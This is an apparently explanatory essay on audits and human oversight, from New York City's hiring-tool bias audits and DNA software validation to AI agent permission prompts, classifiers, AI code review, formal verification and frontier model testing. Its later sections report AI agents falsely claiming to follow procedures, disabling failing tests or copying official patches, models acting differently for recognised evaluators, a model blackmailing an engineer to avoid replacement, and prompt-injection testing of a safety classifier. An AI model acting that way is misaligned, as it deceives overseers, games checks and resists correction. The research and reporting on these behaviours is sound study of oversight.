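The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people who apply for a job or a promotion. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool at least once a year and post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor cannot be someone who helped build or use the tool, or who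 has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a notice on their jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require employers to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

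### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

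If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25.

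The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample. The law also does not require auditors to examine age or disability. In 2023 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law settled its first case about algorithmic hiring, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. That software could have had good ratios in an audit under Local Law 144.

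In small groups, the ratio depends heavily on chance. In one of the city's worked examples, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, but there are only 12 of them. If two more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been about 0.56.

Still, an auditor who calculates these ratios from real applications is making a substantive check, though a narrow one. She is examining what the tool did to people, which is more than the auditors of many safety cases did.

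### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and emailed the employers, and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

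When no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer may or may not be breaking the law, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking it. An employer may not use such software, or may use it but give more weight to something else, in which case the law doesn't apply. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it has hidden on its website or decided not to publish. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

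The main cause is that the law's scope depends on what happens inside the company. Two employers can buy the same software and use it on similar applicants, but only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. An outsider can't tell whether those managers ever disagree with the software. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

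One employer told the researchers that it had complied with the law by no longer using these tools for jobs in New York City. But nobody can estimate how many employers did this, for the same reason that nobody can count violations.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may rarely produce lower ratios, or employers may have published only the favourable results. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were selective, but there is some evidence that they were. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market violate the rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

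An employer has a good reason to withhold an audit that shows a low ratio. If the ratio is on its website, a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which are at most about $547,500 a year. If an employer withholds an audit for this reason, someone has checked the substance, but the public can't tell why the audit is missing.

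### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

There was more bad news than in the earlier study, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Low ratios can still be rare overall, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. The result also shows that not all the audits covered up problems.

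Many of the audits were of little use, however, even when they followed the rules. Some auditors had no real applications to work with and used test data, which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. Only 16% of reports used test data, but in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios provided no information about the tool.

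A more common problem was pooled data, because employers that use the same tool may combine their records for one audit. If one employer interviews the top half of applicants and another the top tenth, the pooled figures may describe neither. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were reading. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to contain results from the same analysis.

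Missing information about applicants could greatly change the results. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The auditor leaves out another 250 people the tool assessed, because their sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

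Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some faults were visible without any knowledge of the software. The city's definition of an impact ratio puts the most selected group's rate in the denominator, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect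 and how to interpret it.

### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of its enforcement over the first two years. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

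*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the issues concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted what they should. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits. The department had an official workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office, but it used neither when it decided whether the 32 companies had broken the law. The documents were public and the expertise was available, which suggests that nobody had made careful reading a priority.

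The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. The department took the 32 from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so even a perfect review could not have found an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

For those employers, the department relied on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who never received a notice probably don't know that software rejected them.

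The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point may be true, but the department lost most of the test complaints and reviewed only employers with published audits, so it would have seen little evidence either way.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to fix the routing of complaints, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use the city's technical experts. It also said it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which would bring it much closer to checking the tools themselves. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found, or to set up a process for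 finding violations that nobody has reported. Without that process, employers that publish nothing face little risk of enforcement.

The department became much more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November law-firm briefing, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who help build cases. It also reports plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. That autumn the department issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that might harm consumers or workers. Its largest settlement of the year, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, was about workers' pay. The new division could examine hiring tools directly, which the department previously lacked the skills to do. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such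 tools affect employees.

### Validating DNA software

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem with software that interprets DNA. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, sometimes in tiny amounts, and an analyst can't reliably separate the profiles by eye. Probabilistic genotyping software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

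Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples whose contributors are known. This validation study should establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In another, the judge counted the software's compliance with published standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

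Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined one of those standards, ASB 018, which a standards body for American forensic science published in 2020. They listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, choosing the most lenient reading where the wording was ambiguous. They then searched each of the five STRmix validation reports in a public repository for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. Separately, they compared the reports with the standard's aims.

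All five reports could pass if the standard is read leniently. Only one, from the Maryland State Police in 2024, claims to comply with it. Of the other four, three predate the standard and one, from New York City's medical examiner in 2021, doesn't mention it. A laboratory could therefore meet this lenient reading without changing anything it already did.

None of the five reports used the software's errors to identify the kinds of sample the laboratory should not use it on, although this was the main purpose of the exercise. Laboratories often did not set an acceptable error rate in advance, so no result could count as a failure. Maryland reported false positives of up to 1.3% and false negatives of up to 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

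Laboratories in Maryland and at the Palm Beach sheriff's office also tested the software under easier conditions than analysts face. They entered the true number of people who contributed to each mixture. In a real case nobody knows that number, so an analyst has to estimate it, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. In New York's tests, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The New York report also said that trained analysts would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested whether they did.

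The size and difficulty of the tests varied too. All five studies checked accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. Even if the software had made no errors on these mixtures, the 95% upper limit on its error rate for them would be about 16% in Maryland and 7% in New York.

The wording of the standard permits all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but the standard does not specify what they must measure. It treats the two as separate tasks, so a laboratory can measure accuracy with the right number and then test separately how the output changes when the number is wrong. The laboratory can meet both requirements and still not know how accurate the software is when its own analysts use it. This is means–ends decoupling, and an inspector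 who compared the report with the standard would have no reason to object.

The study has important limits. Jin and colleagues chose the lenient reading to find out what the standard might allow, and a real accreditation body might be stricter. They examined only five of the hundred or so reports that probably exist, and all five concern one program. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study also doesn't show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any criminal case. It still gives a judge good reason to ask what a laboratory tested before accepting that its validation "complies".

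### The case for a narrow audit

Defenders of such audits can argue that a narrow audit is a first step and produces data nobody had before. This is largely true of Local Law 144. Without the law, the public would have had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups, and Gerchick and colleagues could not have compared 116 audits or published a dataset. Employers don't have to publish these figures for their human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software. Researchers could criticise the five DNA validation studies only because the four laboratories responsible had made their reports public, which most laboratories have not done.

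Early audits also show which rules need changing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the audits and drew lessons for other cities in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, though they run a company that sells the software. Several of the changes Gerchick and colleagues recommend would take little effort. Employers could send every audit to a public register before they use a tool, which would make audits easy to find and stop companies from quietly replacing old ones. Auditors could report ratios at the cut-off the employer actually uses and show how much the missing data could change those ratios.

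A register alone would not solve null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register it. Lawmakers could require every employer that uses scoring software to declare it, including those that claim an exemption. The city could then pick employers at random from these declarations and ask to see how they use the scores.

The danger is that people mistake an audit, which is only a first step, for proof that hiring software is unbiased. An applicant who makes this mistake is worse informed than one who has never heard of the audit. When the law took effect, one news headline said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which no impact ratio can do. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not even give the number of applicants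 in each group.

Other states have taken different approaches from New York City's. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut drew on the city's law but will require notices instead of bias audits when its own rules take effect in October 2027. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers will have some reason to test even though the law doesn't require it. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and an employer there can't defend a ratio of 0.6 by showing that it published the figure on time.

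## Human approval of AI agents and AI-written code

Under New York City's hiring law, a manager's decision can replace an audit. Companies that use AI agents rely on human decisions in a similar way, but need far more of them. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can run commands, edit files and operate other software with little supervision.

People approve the work of AI agents and other software in several ways. With a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to allow an action before taking it. In code review, a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, waits until another developer has read and accepted it. An official may also sign off a decision that software has recommended, such as refusing a benefit. European data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, which gives organisations a legal reason to add a human signature.

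### More changes for the same reviewers

Agents already do a substantial share of the work at the companies that build them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, TheZvi quotes a critic of Anthropic who objects that the company's model, Claude, now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. The figure is a share of tasks, not lines of code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who let its coding agent work without asking permission at each step ship about 25% more pull requests. If their reviewers' hours stay the same, each pull request gets a fifth less review time on average. But these users chose the setting, so they may already have been more productive.

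The queue is easiest to see in security repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to open-source projects, and knew of 629 that the projects had patched, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent. A backlog of repairs is also different from a backlog of reviews, but repairs and reviews compete for the same developers' time. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes* describes a project in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits filed 64 pull requests in a week. Trail of Bits' engineers sorted every finding by hand before passing it on.

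AI-written code may also take more effort to review. The programmer George Hotz argues that its flaws are getting harder to spot, because tidy syntax no longer shows that the author understood the problem. An OpenAI developer known as "roon" expects developers to soon stop reviewing code by hand, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly..."*

### What users do with permission prompts

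Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that anyone is careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. When Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, however, users reject 39% of the plans. They may reject many because they want something else rather than because they see a danger, but they must at least be reading them.

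By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Dangerous commands are too rare for a sample of real sessions to show whether users notice them, so Anthropic had a research firm plant some. The firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them, but not on what.

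The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Surgical teams did much better, objecting to 54% of planted errors, but they had a patient in front of them and a short list to go through. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that fall may come from differences between people, since a tester who clicks through everything will reach 50 prompts sooner.

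The testers were not risking projects of their own. A real developer might be more careful with her company's database, or less careful after a year of harmless prompts. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Still, a real developer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers for the prompt to be a dependable check.

### A classifier in place of the user

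In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the prompts with "auto mode" for most individual and team customers. A second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Together they would have caught 943, so adding the testers would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

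The comparison doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which matters because users tend to switch off a safeguard that raises too many false alarms. It also covers only single commands. The testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so the classifier's advantage would disappear if agents that run for hours without interruption attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands.

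Outside firms tested the classifier as well. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, wrote synthetic attacks and found weaknesses that Anthropic then tried to fix. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the safeguards off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop.

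Real sessions provide weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

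### When a signature makes a system acceptable

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human approval can do harm even when everyone means well. Many policies let an agency use a flawed or controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Green reviewed the evidence and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that requiring it anyway falsely reassures the public, makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should reject, and shifts the blame for a bad decision onto the employee who approved it.

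He proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The experiment with planted commands is the kind of evidence he had in mind, and it supports his doubts about people's ability to supervise. It isn't enough to show that oversight also fails in welfare or immigration decisions, where an official may handle 20 cases a day instead of hundreds of prompts and may know things about the applicant that the software doesn't.

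Human sign-off can serve purposes besides detecting errors. An applicant can ask a named official for reasons, and the official can make an exception. These are good reasons to keep a person who can overrule the software, as long as nobody treats her signature as proof that she checked its work. An agency could find out how much she checks by occasionally slipping in a case the software got wrong.

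### Promising to read every file

Supervisors could save time by relying on an agent's own account of how it did a job. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether such accounts are true. Agents had to examine 50 files and could either open them one at a time or use a batch tool that handled them all at once. The software around each agent logged every tool it used. Shin measured the share of files each agent opened individually and, separately, whether it claimed to follow the procedure.

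The main experiment used six models from 2024 and 2025, with ten sessions for each model and wording. The table shows the percentage of files the models opened individually.

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | Default wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
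| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

With the default wording, the models claimed to comply in at least 90% of sessions but never complied. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but used the batch tool.

The zeros are less damning than they look. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which by itself doesn't rule out a batch tool. When the user forbade batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. A single correction partway through also worked in all 30 sessions that had started with the default wording. But GPT-4o ignored the explicit ban completely, and a model that says it read each file when it didn't has made a false statement, whatever the user asked for. Oddly, a deadline made every model more compliant when it ought to encourage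 shortcuts, which suggests that the rates depend heavily on small changes in wording. Newer models may also behave differently.

Compliance also varied with the kind of procedure. The models complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision, which a reader of the record would see. They complied only 4% of the time when told to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, even though this task offered no batch tool as a shortcut.

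Shin explains this gap with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Developers train language models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and if those raters see only the text, a model gets no extra reward for doing the work it describes. Shin's proof shows that such a reward can't distinguish an agent that did the work from one that only said so. Shin also concludes that agents will inevitably skip the work, which requires the further assumption that training favours whatever behaviour takes less effort. The proof doesn't apply to training that rewards what an agent does, for instance by running its code.

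Nine people also tried to classify 29 pairs of sessions from their text alone. Their majority verdict recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Random guessing would probably have got a few of these right, so the raters may have become suspicious of everything. AI judges reading the same text averaged 40–53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Shin argues that no reader can do well from text alone, but the proof assumes that the text contains no clue to the hidden part of the agent's behaviour. In practice the text may contain one, such as a detail that appears only on the last page of a file.

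An agent's report on its own work therefore deserves about as much trust as a fire-door log that the caretaker fills in from his office. The report may well be accurate. In one test of AI patches, an agent looked up the official fix on the web and disclosed this, citing the page. But a supervisor needs a log that other software keeps and the agent can't edit. Even that log shows only that the agent opened a file, not that it took in the contents. To test whether it did, Shin's benchmark uses files with planted errors and measures how many the agent reports.

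These models were best at following the procedure that required them to write down their reasons, so a complete set of reasons is weak evidence that they followed the other procedures. This is a problem for any rule that requires agents to document their reasoning.

### AI reviewers

Other AI systems can read the code when there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measures how much these systems miss. A logic bug breaks a rule the program is supposed to follow, often an unwritten one, and the program may keep running as if nothing were wrong. The researchers collected 21 such bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, from four widely used open-source projects. They gave a model the faulty code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently.

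Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code unaided, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the program was breaking. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 without being told the rule.

Some of these successes may come from memory, since recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled, and ten of the other 12. The models also had three attempts at each bug, so a single review would probably catch fewer. But the projects' own developers had once missed all of these bugs, and the models also found 316 others, 127 of which Anthropic was still reporting to the projects.

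False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In an earlier search of more than 1,000 projects, Anthropic's AI produced 23,019 findings. Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That is a good rate, but it still means about 165 false reports.

An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, both copies may misunderstand the task in the same way, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the code is correct. A company can test how well the reviewer catches bugs by planting some, including kinds that the writing model tends to make.

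### Fixes that pass the test

An automated test runs a program and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Repeating a test takes almost no effort, so a company can run thousands on every change. But an agent can unintentionally defeat a test by satisfying it in a way its author didn't foresee.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University asked AI agents to fix 112 real security bugs from 84 projects. Many benchmarks count a bug as fixed if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest of the Claude models they compared stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time, so roughly a third of its apparent fixes were inadequate.

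In one example, the right patch fixed the program's logic, while another raised an error whenever the input looked unusual. Both stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but the second would have rejected input the program was supposed to accept. The researchers call a patch that only blocks the path to the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because developers will stop looking for the flaw.

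The agents sometimes got access to the answers. One found a configuration file that pointed to the official patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly. Hotz mentions models that disable a failing test and then report that every test passed. A company can prevent this by keeping the tests where the agent can't read or change them. Tests can also wrongly fail an agent, as when the benchmark rejected a correct fix because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' own.

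Guidance made a large difference to AI-written security patches, as it did in the search for logic bugs. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* describes an experiment by the security company 1Password in which two models wrote 6,080 patches for six flaws. Only 26% fully solved the problem. Correct guidance raised that to 65%, and misleading guidance cut it to 15.2%. Six flaws are too few to establish a general success rate.

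### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Tests check a program on some inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone writes a specification that states precisely what the program must do, then proves that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker examines every step. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

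Formally verifying a single program used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a software verification company.

Claude began with fuzz tests that developers had already written for the libraries. These tests feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned them into formal specifications and wrote about 180 million lines of proof. A typical proof was 600,000 lines long, far more than anyone could read. An established checker called Rocq confirmed that the proofs met the specifications. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code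 and proved the new version.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test hands data to a library. For each one, they show that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has the program check as it runs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only for programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in a single file.

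This is a strong guarantee about a narrow property. Attackers often use memory errors to break into computers, and a proof that rules them out gives more assurance than any number of successful tests. But an image library could turn every photograph upside down and still satisfy the specification, unless one of the assertions checked the orientation. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach, or the different machine code that the same library compiles to on a typical laptop. The size limit matters too, since one bug the project found only appeared with an input of about 64 MB.

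### Who checks the specification

Rocq can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but not that the specification describes what people want. For the 123 libraries, somebody has to compare Claude's formal statements with the original fuzz tests and judge whether the model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. This is probably manageable, because "doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every library. It becomes much harder when the specification has to describe what a payment system should do. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, say that specification has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

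A faulty specification can go unnoticed for a long time. Symbolic Software (2026) alleges that the specification the company Cryspen wrote for an encryption library computed something different from the official standard. According to this account, Cryspen had also told its tools to accept one module's proof without checking it, so nobody discovered that the code and the specification disagreed. A status page still listed the module as verified. Cryspen has published a response, and the account here gives only one side of the dispute. If the account is right, a customer who read the status page learned less than one who ran the code against the standard's own examples.

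The specification may also describe something other than the program that runs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a simplified model of its blockchain software, which did not show whether the real code matched the model. Claude's proofs avoid this gap because they are about the compiled code itself. FlashProve, a tool for proving which AI model wrote a reply, has a research paper, a formal protocol and running code that may not all match, and a person has to read the formal statements to find out, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

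The software that a proof relies on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software that ran it, which the proof didn't cover. Lean, a proof checker like Rocq, had a bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let a false proof through, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Such bugs are rare, and running a second, independent checker protects well against them.

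Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run a verification company, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications as well as the code. Developers can test a specification by deliberately breaking the program. If they make a payment system charge a customer twice and the proof still goes through, the specification is too weak. This method finds only the omissions that somebody thinks to check for, so ordinary testing remains useful. The head of the testing company Antithesis says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

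Reading specifications is still a better use of an approver's time than reading commands. A specification is usually much shorter than its proof, and the reader has to decide what the program ought to do, as when reviewing an agent's plan. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests, so they seem willing to think about that kind of question. But plans are in plain English, and most managers and many programmers would need training before they could find a mistake in a formal specification.

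## Audits of frontier AI developers

Anthropic could use Claude to prove that 123 libraries don't crash because a crash is easy to define. Nobody has a comparable definition of how a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, should behave in every conversation and task, so developers have to test their models on examples. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they can't establish how a model will behave outside testing.

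Audits are difficult partly because evaluators can test only a limited sample of sessions. If an evaluator runs 10,000 sessions and sees nothing harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful sessions is about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a million sessions a day could still do harm in about 300 of them. Even this limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which evaluators can't assume.

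### Models that recognise the evaluator

In 2025 evaluators tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views. According to Fortune (2025), the model replied that it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about their intentions. The evaluators called this test "somewhat clumsy". The model might not have remarked on a more realistic test, but it could still have recognised it as one.

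In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models also adapt to who seems to be asking. Programs such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the text the model reads, and models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks under different user identities. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could report less confidence about their own behaviour, treat potentially harmful requests with less suspicion, and reason more often.

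According to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average but varied between models and between the people the models recognised. A small average effect hardly matters in a test of common behaviour, such as how often a model makes arithmetic mistakes, but it matters more when the evaluator is looking for something rare, because an average can conceal a large change in a few cases. Many evaluators are AI researchers with recognisable names, so they may see slightly different behaviour than other users do, although the finding doesn't show that models try to deceive them. Evaluators can easily remove an email address from the model's input, but a writing style is harder to disguise.

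Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, so evaluators have lost one way of spotting the problem.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Such a sample would still be a good way to check whether test results hold for everyday behaviour, but it would almost never include a disaster that happens once in a million sessions.

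### From 120 pages to 244

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had 120 pages, according to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Later cards were reportedly longer, with about 148 pages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 232 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 244 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's revised safety policy adds a Risk Report every three to six months, as TheZvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The August 2026 report has 186 pages.

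Page counts don't measure how much of this growth is new evidence. A test adds evidence if its result could have changed somebody's mind, and some of the tests in the Opus 4 card clearly meet that standard. In one, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences for itself, the model frequently chose to blackmail the engineer.

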